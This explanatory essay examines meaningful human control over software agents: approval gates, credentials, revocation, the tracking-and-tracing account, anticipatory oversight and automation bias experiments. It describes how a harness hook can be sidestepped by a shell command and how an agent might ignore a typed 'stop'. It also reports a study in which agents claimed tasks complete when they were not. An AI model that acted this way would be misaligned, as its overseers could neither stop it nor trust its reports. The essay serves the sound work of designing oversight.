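# Meaningful human control over autonomous software agents

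## What it takes to control a software agent

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database connection. Most new agents are built around a large language model, the same kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies. A chatbot's mistake leaves its user with a bad answer, but an agent may mistakenly delete a file or send a payment before anyone reads its output. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that take actions toward complex goals over time, under "only limited or intermittent human oversight".

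Meaningful human control means that people's reasons and decisions shape what a system does. The word "meaningful" distinguishes it from a weaker arrangement that is easy to set up, in which a person sits at a screen with a button but the outcome would have been the same without them. Philosophers define meaningful control by two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed, and tracing requires that some person understands the system well enough to answer for what it does. A more mechanical approach starts with how an agent works and looks for the places where a person's decision could make a difference.

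### The agent's loop

The language model inside an agent only produces text. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers building on its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, and other software, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. Bolin (2026) of OpenAI describes the same arrangement for the company's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

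Suppose a company's cloud storage has filled up with old project folders, and an employee tells an agent to delete those nobody has opened for two years but keep anything legal or financial. The harness sends the model a prompt containing this instruction and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a request to list the folders and when each was last used. The harness forwards the request to the storage provider with a credential, a secret token that lets its holder act on the account. The provider checks the token and returns the list, the harness adds the list to the prompt, and the model runs again. This time it requests the deletion of a folder called "Harbour project". The harness sends that request with the same token, and the provider deletes the folder. The harness adds the confirmation to the prompt, and the model picks the next folder. The cycle ends when the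 model produces a message with no request, such as "I removed 61 unused folders."

The provider received a well-formed request and a valid token, but not the instruction about legal documents. If the only signed copy of a lease was in the Harbour folder and nobody had opened it since the signing, that copy is now gone, even though the harness and the provider both worked as designed.

Bolin notes that an agent in such a loop might make hundreds of tool calls before it hands the conversation back to the user. The prompt grows with every call, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses eventually replace the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns programmers that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost at this step, and advises them to put lasting rules in a file that the harness sends again with every request.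 The summary could omit the employee's remark about legal documents, which was typed only once, at the start.

### Three powers, inside and outside

A person can have three powers over this loop: to approve an action before it happens, to grant or withhold the credential, and to revoke authority already given. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines granting as authorising and revoking as taking away access that someone previously had. Its glossary also defines a "prescript", now called an approval gate, as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access".

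Each power can be implemented in the prompt, in the harness, or in systems beyond the harness. A rule in the prompt is text that the model takes into account, so it works only if the model's output follows it. A rule in the harness applies whatever the model produces, but the harness is part of the agent and often runs on the same machine and under the same user account as the commands it is supposed to restrain. The agent can only send requests to systems beyond the harness, such as the storage provider or a second person's account. A power is outside the agent's execution if it still works after the model has erred and the harness has failed.

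One product can apply controls in more than one place. In Codex, as Bolin described it in January 2026, the harness adds a prompt message about file permissions, network access and when to ask the user. The tool that runs shell commands operates inside a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. Tools from other suppliers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

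**Approval.** The employee could add a sentence to the instruction: ask me before deleting anything. The model will probably comply, but if it requests a deletion without asking, nothing makes the harness wait. A better harness pauses every deletion until the employee approves it. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, programmers can attach a hook, which is code that runs before a tool call and can block it. Hooks run in the application, separately from the text the model works from, so they remain in place when that text is summarized. Anthropic notes that after a refusal, the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A hook that blocks only the "delete folder" tool does not stop a shell command that sends the same deletion with the same token. An approval requirement at the storage provider covers both, because the provider holds the deletion until an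 administrator confirms it from an account the agent cannot reach.

The drawback of the outside gate is that the provider knows the folder and the token but very little about the reason for the request. The administrator needs context, and most of it is in the agent's conversation. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear instead of long logs. In one of its case studies, CodeBuddy, the coding assistant of the Chinese company Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language and points out their side effects. That must help, but if the model that proposed the command also writes the explanation, the approval again depends partly on the agent.

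**Credentials.** If the token is in a settings file that the agent's commands can read, the agent can do anything within the token's scope (the actions and resources it permits), regardless of its instructions or what anyone has approved. To limit this, the company can have the provider issue a token that only permits moving folders in one directory to a recoverable bin and expires at six in the evening. Or it can withhold the token from the agent and have a separate service attach it to requests that pass a check. IMDA recommends authority that is narrow, limited in time and no wider than that of the person who grants it. It also prefers restricting access to a tool over prompting the agent not to use it.

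The same guidance describes a strict version at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company that uses an agent for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that names the employee records the agent may use and caps the bank transfer. Protected hardware checks each action against those terms and blocks any that violate them. The agent never receives the salaries or account numbers. The case study reports no attacks or failures, so it is evidence that such a design can run a payroll, but not yet of how well the design withstands attacks or failures.

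**Revocation.** If the employee sees a wrong deletion and types "stop", the harness may pass this to the model as one more message. The agent then stops only if the model's next output contains no further request. A key that ends the loop works whatever the model outputs, but a harness can enforce a limit only when it checks. For example, the software in Anthropic's kit compares the cost with the spending cap after each model response arrives, so spending can exceed the cap by the price of that response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. The company can also revoke access from outside by cancelling the token with the provider. The next request then fails, even if nobody can find the machine on which the agent is running.

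That holds only if the provider checks the token every time. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a system which remembers the result of an earlier check must update its memory when someone's authority changes. They also saw a dilemma in revoking access while a person is using a file, since letting them finish may be unacceptable and cutting them off may seriously damage their work. An agent halfway through reorganising a directory poses the same dilemma. If the agent was using the employee's token, cancelling it also locks out the employee, which is a reason to hesitate when the agent needs to be stopped. An agent with its own identity, which IMDA recommends mainly for accountability, can lose its authority without affecting the employee's, though revoking that authority does not restore the lease.

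### In, on and over the loop

A person in the loop decides each action before it takes effect. A person on the loop lets the agent act, watches, and intervenes when something looks wrong. Both phrases were in use in the debate on autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) used them for degrees of human command over force, and Human Rights Watch (2013) added that a person whose supervision is very limited may be on the loop in name only. A person over the loop sets the rules before the agent starts, including which folders and token it may use and which actions need approval.

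Sources disagree on what "human-over-the-loop" means. The *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), uses it for a supervisory role. Shepherdson (2026), in *Part I: 'Human-in-the-Loop' Is Not a Magic Wand*, reserves it for the committees, auditors and executives who decide whether a system should run at all. The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines used "human-in-command" alongside "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop", as AIwire's *EU Promotes 'Human-Centric' AI* (2019) reported. When an agent works faster than people read, setting rules in advance is the part of human control that most needs a name.

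Each position has a drawback in the storage job. In the loop, the employee faces 61 questions. On the loop, if the agent deletes a folder every second and the employee takes twenty seconds to notice a mistake, about twenty more folders will be gone by then, which is tolerable only if they can be recovered from a bin. Over the loop, the rule works at the agent's speed but covers only what its author foresaw, and nobody foresaw a lease in a project folder. A 2026 opinion piece carried by Singapore Law Watch argues for rules with the example of an assistant that may spend $20 on stationery without asking, whereas the writer would want to be consulted about spending $20,000. The writer also expects that anyone who receives hundreds of approval requests a day will end up clicking without thinking.

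In practice, organisations mix these positions. Dayos, a business software company in IMDA's case studies, scored every type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, now go through with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes. People set all of these rules before the agent handled its first request, so the decision to put an engineer in the loop was itself an exercise of control over the loop.

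### Least privilege and separation of duties

Anyone who has to draw such lines can borrow from older fields. One of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial is least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder had accidents in mind as much as attacks. Fewer privileges mean less damage from an error and fewer programs to examine after a misuse. As *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts, Saltzer had published a list of five principles the year before the tutorial, drawn from his work on Multics, an early computer system with many simultaneous users.

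Agents make the principle of least privilege harder to apply. A programmer writing a payroll program in 1975 could list the permissions it needed because its steps were fixed. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so whoever issues its access token has to guess what it will need, and has a strong incentive to grant too much so that the job does not stall. IMDA acknowledges that existing authorisation systems mostly work with scopes fixed in advance, while agents may need permissions that change with the task.

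Separation of duties, the rule that no single party may both request and authorise a sensitive action, comes from accounting. In a careful purchasing department, the clerk who orders goods does not also confirm their arrival and release the payment, so a false order takes at least two people. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) brought such commercial practices into computer security. Most discussion in the field had been about keeping secrets, under the influence of the US Department of Defense, but Clark and Wilson argued that a business's first concern is keeping its data correct. Saltzer and Schroeder's list includes a closely related rule, which is to require two keys for a lock, as on a bank's safe-deposit box, so that one accident or deception is not enough to open it.

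For the storage agent, the rule means the model that requests a deletion cannot also confirm it. Read strictly, the rule also excludes confirmation by a harness whose settings the agent can edit. Whether a second model can be the approver is harder to decide. The second model counts as a separate party to the extent that its mistakes are independent of the first model's, and much less so if the same misleading file name would fool both.

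### Good behaviour and blame

Gardhouse and colleagues open with a case that bears on whether these controls would still be needed if models were reliable enough. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small vending machine in its office. The agent found suppliers, adjusted its stock to what employees liked and seemed to be succeeding, but by the end of the month it had lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better models and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in the office. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

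Models have improved a great deal since, so this story doesn't show how often current agents fail. It does show that a good record in one setting is weak evidence about another. A company whose agent almost never errs can sensibly require approval for fewer of its actions, but the model's good behaviour doesn't give the company the power to make it act differently. If the company decides at noon that the Harbour folder must stay, good behaviour protects the folder only if the model learns of the decision and acts on it, whereas cancelling the agent's token protects the folder even if the model does neither.

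Control also differs from having someone to blame. Organisations need to settle who answers for an agent, and IMDA suggests how to divide the responsibilities among executives, product teams, security staff and users, but assigning responsibility does not by itself prevent deletions. As Shepherdson puts it, a reviewer with no authority to override the AI "is not in control", and even one who has the authority needs the expertise, time and evidence to challenge what the system proposes. A reviewer without these takes the blame for a decision they didn't really make. Someone can also have the power to act without being responsible for doing so, as when an administrator could have cancelled the token but nobody had made it their job.

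A description of the loop cannot answer two remaining questions. The first is whether approval, credentials and revocation must all stay outside the agent's own execution, or whether a well-made harness can safely hold some of them. The second is how well supervisors do their job. Every one of these powers ultimately rests with a supervisor, someone assigned to watch, approve, correct or stop the agent, and supervisors are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence.

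## The philosophical account: tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about weapons. In early 2013 the British government assured Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons, compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence document. The ministry had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. Such an aircraft would not strictly break the promise, because a person would still have set its mission parameters. Article 36 held that this was not enough and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The operator would need to know the target area, why the system had selected a particular object,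 and what the weapon would do there. A person would have to start the attack by a positive action, and the people involved would have to be accountable for the result.

In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats in Geneva, Article 36 argued from two extremes. Few states would defend a weapon that moved freely and killed without reporting to anyone, and a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not control the weapon. A government can accept both points without committing itself to a position on the cases in between. Article 36 (2016) acknowledged that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the necessary control "requires further definition", and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would have left the same question open.

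Diplomats could therefore agree on the phrase while meaning different things by it. Delegations from 87 countries attended the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control*, the phrase became a major theme there, and five European states strongly supported human control over individual attacks. Others had dropped "over individual attacks" from the phrase. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the resulting readings as control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. The phrase is just as ambiguous for software agents. A company may control which agent it installs, which dangerous tools the agent can use, or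 each action the agent takes, and call any of these human control.

In November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross again urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). The same week, a conference of 128 states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

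### A theory borrowed from the free will debate

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft, tried to supply the missing content in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from the much older question of when a person is in control of their own actions. Fischer and Ravizza had answered it in 1998 with a theory of "guidance control", which has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that in a wide range of circumstances it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and to act on it. An agoraphobic fails this condition if he sees someone in the street who needs help and agrees that he ought to go out, but cannot. Second, the process must be the person's own. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails this condition because the reasons are somebody else's. Someone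 who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it, because they have adopted the coin as their way of deciding, and they are therefore responsible for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, so both conditions apply to it too. They draw on Fischer and Ravizza, who, as compatibilists, hold that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. A compatibilist can therefore ask whether the person and machine together still respond to reasons in the right way. Some opponents of compatibilism base responsibility on a special human power to escape causes, and to them, handing a decision to a machine may seem to remove responsibility.

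### Tracking

The tracking condition says that a system must respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the meaning of "respond" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On Nozick's view, a person knows that something is so only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Applied to a reason R and a behaviour B, the pair of conditions becomes:

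- if R held, the system would do B;
- if R did not hold, the system would not do B.

Both are claims about what would happen in other circumstances, so a record of good results cannot establish them. A standard example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very successfully by relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The storage agent of the previous section fails in the same way once the harness's summary has dropped the employee's remark about legal documents. It would then delete the same folders whether or not the employee wanted leases kept. This would be a failure even if no folder happened to contain a lease and the run looked perfect.

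Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because that suits her strategy. The weapon is under meaningful human control, and she is guilty, because it responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and to the features of the battlefield that she wants it to respond to. Control in this sense is necessary for a system to be morally acceptable, but far from sufficient.

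The tracking condition applies to the whole system of people, machines, surroundings and rules. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still meet it if the city gives the car a separate lane. By the same reasoning, a storage provider that holds every deletion for an administrator to review can improve tracking as much as a better model can.

### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of control when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink before driving.

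With complex machines, responsibility can trace back to people other than the operator. An airliner's collision avoidance system takes over in split-second emergencies, though the pilot can override it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the pilot has a duty to check beforehand, personally or through inspectors, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. A pilot who has checked, knows when to override and accepts that he will answer for the flight satisfies the tracing condition. If the check was sound but an engineer made a mistake in the design, the engineer is responsible. Designers also have a duty to give users a system that permits such checks.

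The tracing condition fails when the two kinds of understanding are split between different people. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Every necessary piece of understanding exists somewhere in the organisation, but nobody has enough of it to prevent an accident. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the main purpose of tracing is to prevent such accidents, and finding someone to blame is secondary.

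### Near reasons and distant ones

Tracking the relevant reasons is hard because a person usually has many reasons at once. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arranged these reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the action, such as the intention to send this draft now. Distal reasons are more remote and general, such as a commitment to keep unpublished work confidential. One turn of a steering wheel may serve the intention to leave the motorway, the plan to get home, and the wish to be rested for work tomorrow. Laws and social norms are more distal still, and are reasons held by legislators or society at large rather than by the driver.

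A system can track a person's near reasons without tracking their more distant ones. In 2016 a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and its driver died. The car would have braked if he had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his proximal intentions. He also intended to arrive safely, but the car was not built to serve that intention when he was inattentive. It could not detect that he was unready to take over and respond by pulling into the emergency lane. An email agent fails in the same way if it sends every draft it is told to, including one with a confidential manuscript attached.

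Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control, if the added automation serves reasons that the person would otherwise fail to act on. Under the simple rule they sketch, the machine follows a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, and among the reasons that pass this test, it follows the most proximal. In one of their examples, Lucy is driving through fog and her car swerves around a wreck she has not seen, which serves her plan to get home safely. In another, John wants to drive past the same wreck, but the car takes over the driving, pulls over and tells him to go and help.

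John's car is under someone else's control. A software agent built to the same rule might ignore a supervisor's typed "stop" because stopping conflicts with her larger plan. The rule is only an example, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that other policies could favour proximal reasons. If an agent can misread its user's plans, there is a good case for making it obey an instruction to stop without weighing that instruction against other reasons.

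### Making the account usable

Engineers have found the two conditions too abstract to use in design. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews several attempts to help them. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, where the weapon will operate and how it will perform its task, and the "then" part states the kind of human control required. Some cases require a person to control every critical event, while others only require a person to watch and intervene, or to confine the weapon to a set area beforehand. For automated vehicles, Calvert and colleagues devised a score for how much meaningful control each person involved, from driver to designer, can exert.

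Calvert worries that these efforts are diverging, with each tied to its own industry. He proposes operational principles for any autonomous system, drawn from work on defence, driving and healthcare and from related concepts. A general framework then breaks a system into components and matches them with the people and processes that can influence them, whether nearby or distant. The emphasis on distant people corrects an earlier framework for weapons, which Calvert faults for including no human but the operator. For the storage agent, looking for points of control only as far as the employee would miss whoever issued the token and the provider's administrator. The framework still leaves each industry to work out the detailed conditions for its own systems, including how responsive they must be.

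### Oversight before the agent acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026) applies the account to software agents. In its example, the head of a research group has an agent handle her professional correspondence. Dozens of times an hour, this "secretary agent" sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests or passes items to her. If she approves each action, she might as well answer the mail herself, but if she only reviews the overall pattern afterwards, she learns of any harm too late to prevent it.

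The proposed solution builds on an old division of a supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Automation makes monitoring the hardest of these to do well, so Baum and colleagues focus more on the work before and after the run. Managers who delegate to people do much the same, but they can rely on shared training and can ask a subordinate whether she sees why something matters. A principal has no such assurance with a software agent, so she has to write down her distal reasons. This document, the "normative agenda", states the purposes of the job, the limits of the agent's authority, the values and norms it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back.

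In the specification phase, the group leader might write that the agent should handle routine mail, may decline meetings but not agree to funding terms, must treat unpublished work as confidential, and must ask her before answering a complaint. Much of this specification comes from her roles as supervisor, colleague and employee. Few of the rules can be absolute. For instance, permission to decline unsolicited media requests should no longer apply when the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator.

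The agent then declines one meeting because the slot is taken and another because the topic is marginal. Each refusal is defensible, but students tend to ask for supervision at short notice and older commitments take priority, so over a week the agent mostly turns down students. It also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents, each time for a plausible reason, until the confidential work is circulating widely.

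In the inspection phase, she reviews the week as a whole. She sees from the pattern that she has always put her students before most visitors, though she never wrote this priority down. She adds it to the agenda, tightens the rule on manuscripts, and starts the next run. Baum and colleagues call this cycle a spiral because each round should make the agenda more precise, though it is never finished.

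Things can go wrong at four points. Specification fails if she carelessly leaves out the priority for students, and she answers for that. Translation fails if she writes "students first, unless a deadline is near" and the software reduces it to a crude list of permitted senders, or never passes her revision to the running agent. Compliance fails if the rule reaches the agent intact and the agent turns students away anyway. The provider answers for both translation and compliance failures. Inspection fails if she skips the review, which is her fault, or if the system produces a million log entries that nobody could read, which is the provider's.

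Baum and colleagues recognise that an agenda is only a statement of intent unless something enforces it. They therefore combine training that makes the model responsive to reasons, restrictions built into the agent's own decision process, and containment outside the agent, such as sandboxes and monitors. The secretary example shows why they want all three. A mail server can block a manuscript from being sent outside the university, whatever the model produces, but it cannot detect that students are losing out to journalists, so that part of the agenda depends on the model's judgement and on the review.

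The review also needs some independence from the agent. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 test of live agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which some agents reported a task as complete when the system's state showed it was not. A group leader who reads only the agent's summary of its week could miss what she is looking for. The proposal is a philosophical specification and has not been tested. Its proponents doubt that current systems meet it and would postpone high-risk uses until some do.

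### Must someone decide at the moment of action?

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda disagrees, arguing that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures can keep control of a weapon even if nobody takes part in the final stage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control need not be close in time or space to its effects, but they do not share Roorda's confidence in existing procedures. Before deploying such a weapon, a general would have to judge its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, and the chance that the enemy could take it over, among other things, and an official duty to understand all this does not ensure that the general does.

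Tracking does, however, require some control during the run, because people change their minds while agents are working. Article 36 noted that a commander's intent may shift after a weapon is launched and that information goes stale, so a system that runs for long may need a way for someone to intervene in time. The escalation conditions in an agenda let the agent call in its principal, but they do not help when she has changed her mind about something that does not prompt the agent to ask. Baum and colleagues present their method as a complement to live intervention. The group leader need not approve each email, but she still needs a working way to stop the agent.

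### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human. Those reasons may belong to the user, the designer or the legislator, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave the choice among them to moral and political argument. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) adds that the system must track normative reasons, meaning considerations that really count for or against an action, whether or not they move the user. But many consequentialists think that such reasons apply to everyone alike. If they are right, a system's tracking a reason cannot show whose reason it is, and so cannot help to settle who is responsible.

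Baum and colleagues reply that a person's roles make certain reasons hers. The group leader has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her university and a duty to mentor these students as their supervisor, so an agent that tracks these reasons is tracking hers. This account works well for one person with settled roles. It does not settle what she should do when a student needs her on the day a funder expects a report, but it makes clear that the decision is hers. The students' interests enter the account through her duties to them, and their power to challenge the agent's conduct depends on institutions that software cannot supply.

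The reply is also limited in scope. Baum and colleagues set aside cases in which several people share the oversight, agents negotiate with one another, or the principal is an institution. The last exclusion is large because it covers any agent that works for a company as such, like the one clearing out the storage account.

### Answering for what nobody could foresee

Suppose the group leader set a sound agenda and reviewed diligently, but a confidential draft still leaks through a kind of exchange that no earlier run had revealed. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that she is not answerable for the leak. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it, and she had none.

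Kiener, one of the proposal's four authors, replies that there is an earlier kind of opportunity. She could take precautions against leaks in general, and taking them is already a response to the reasons against leaking. Since her role obliged her to guard against this type of harm, she owes those affected an answer even though she did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with offences that require neither intention nor negligence. She can be answerable without being blameworthy. She may answer by showing that the agenda was right as it stood, or by admitting a gap and explaining why she could not have known of it. The provider may also owe an answer, and neither party's answerability reduces the other's.

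The position is plausible partly because it requires so little. It guarantees that someone must explain, but leaves open who must bear the consequences. It is also easier to satisfy than the tracing condition it is supposed to put into practice. The overconfident commanders of the 2018 account fail tracing because they do not understand their weapon, yet they would still be answerable under strict answerability because of their role. Strict answerability therefore ensures that someone must answer, but not that anyone understands the weapon. Baum and colleagues can respond that people who treat their obligation as a formality have not met it, and that if nobody can properly oversee an agent, the obligation is to refrain from using it. This reply restores the stricter standard, but by constraining the decision to deploy rather than through answerability.

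### An illusion of control

Written agendas, inspection records and revision histories look like control whether or not anyone exercises it. Baum and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, and warn of "oversight theatre" that satisfies a regulator and changes nothing. The danger is real for a method that they also recommend as a way to meet the legal duty of human oversight in the EU's AI Act. They reply that their requirements make the pretence easier to detect, but concede that they don't prevent it. A real agenda includes reasons as well as boxes to tick, a real inspection involves checking for patterns across many actions, and the principal must answer for the outcome however complete her paperwork is.

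The tracking condition suggests a more direct check. The group leader could delete the priority for students from a copy of the agenda and run the same week's mail through the agent in a sandbox. If the agent declines the same meetings, that line of the agenda had no effect. Baum and colleagues already recommend simulated runs for testing a draft agenda, and the same tools would work here.

No such experiment can show whether she will keep reading the records carefully. The method replaces hundreds of small approvals with long reviews, in which she has to notice what is missing from a week of reasonable-looking decisions. Baum and colleagues expect that a principal without good tools and protected time will fail at this even if the software is sound. They leave open how many records a reviewer can read before her attention lapses, and the experimental evidence on people who supervise automated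 systems is not encouraging.

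## Automation bias: what experiments show about human supervisors

People who work with an automated aid are prone to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person acts on the aid's wrong output, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. Suppose the storage provider adds software that marks risky deletions in red. An administrator who allows the signed lease to be deleted because nothing is marked red makes an error of omission. The administrator makes an error of commission by deleting a folder that the software wrongly labels "duplicate", even though the file list beside the label shows that it is not.

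Automation bias covers two kinds of error: missing a problem because the automated system didn't flag it, and following the system's advice when it is wrong. Complacency, a related term, means monitoring a system too loosely when it usually works. Much of the early evidence on automation bias and complacency comes from flight simulations, where experimenters could decide exactly when the automation would fail.

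### Students, pilots and a fallible aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 undergraduates fly eight short simulated flights. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Both groups knew that the gauges and the map were always right, and the group with the aid also knew that it could fail. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

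*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) described an experiment in which students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students using it followed the instruction 65% of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

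The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, the aid was 94% reliable both at announcing events and at giving instructions, but the students estimated its reliability at about 82%. These figures don't fit the obvious explanation, that they trusted the aid too much. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they completed the questionnaire afterwards, so it can't show whether the attitude or the errors came first. Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. Based on these totals, an employer would be right to keep the aid unless the twelve events on which it failed were the ones that mattered most.

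The participants were students using a simple simulator, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as flight crews. But professional pilots have made the same kind of error. Aviation Today described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of the message, yet afterwards said that such a message alone would not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also tested pilots and found that they tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A supervisor's sincere report of having checked something is therefore weak evidence that they did.

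Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had already studied how an aid's track record affects the person watching it. Forty people flew a simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one. When monitoring was the only task, people did it very well whether reliability was constant or alternating.

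Both results matter for software agents. An agent that has behaved the same way for weeks has the kind of consistent record that made people less attentive in the simulator, and people usually hand work to an agent so that they can do something else. Someone monitoring the agent full-time might do better, but no session lasted more than half an hour, so the experiment can't show how long that would last.

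### The skill a supervisor stops using

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, also put the limit for watching a source of information on which little happens at about half an hour, citing earlier research on vigilance. Her larger concern was how automation affects operators over years. Designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the rest to an operator, who mostly watches and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary running because the plant is already behaving strangely, yet the operator has had less practice than before. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from the attempts to correct it.

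Supervisors also lose track of the system's current state. Manual operators would arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must suddenly respond to an alarm hasn't had that preparation and has to act on very little information. Someone who opens an agent's session at its two-hundredth tool call is in much the same position.

Bainbridge also doubted that monitoring made sense as a job. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for that either. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she concluded. She based her argument on other people's studies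 and examples from industry. She also predicted that the first people to monitor an automated plant would rely on skills they learned as manual operators, and that their successors would not have those skills. This prediction is hard to test quickly. Programmers who learned to code before agents existed may be in the same position as that first generation.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and treated the two as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and neither simple practice nor an instruction to be careful reliably removes them.

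### Studies with current AI

Many of the experiments now come from medicine. Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, in random order and 14 days apart. With the AI, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Wang and colleagues attributed 132 (45.5%) of the 290 remaining mistakes to automation bias, meaning that the clinician was right without the AI but wrong after seeing its incorrect diagnosis. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) cites the figure as an example of the automation bias that the EU's AI Act requires overseers to remain alert to.

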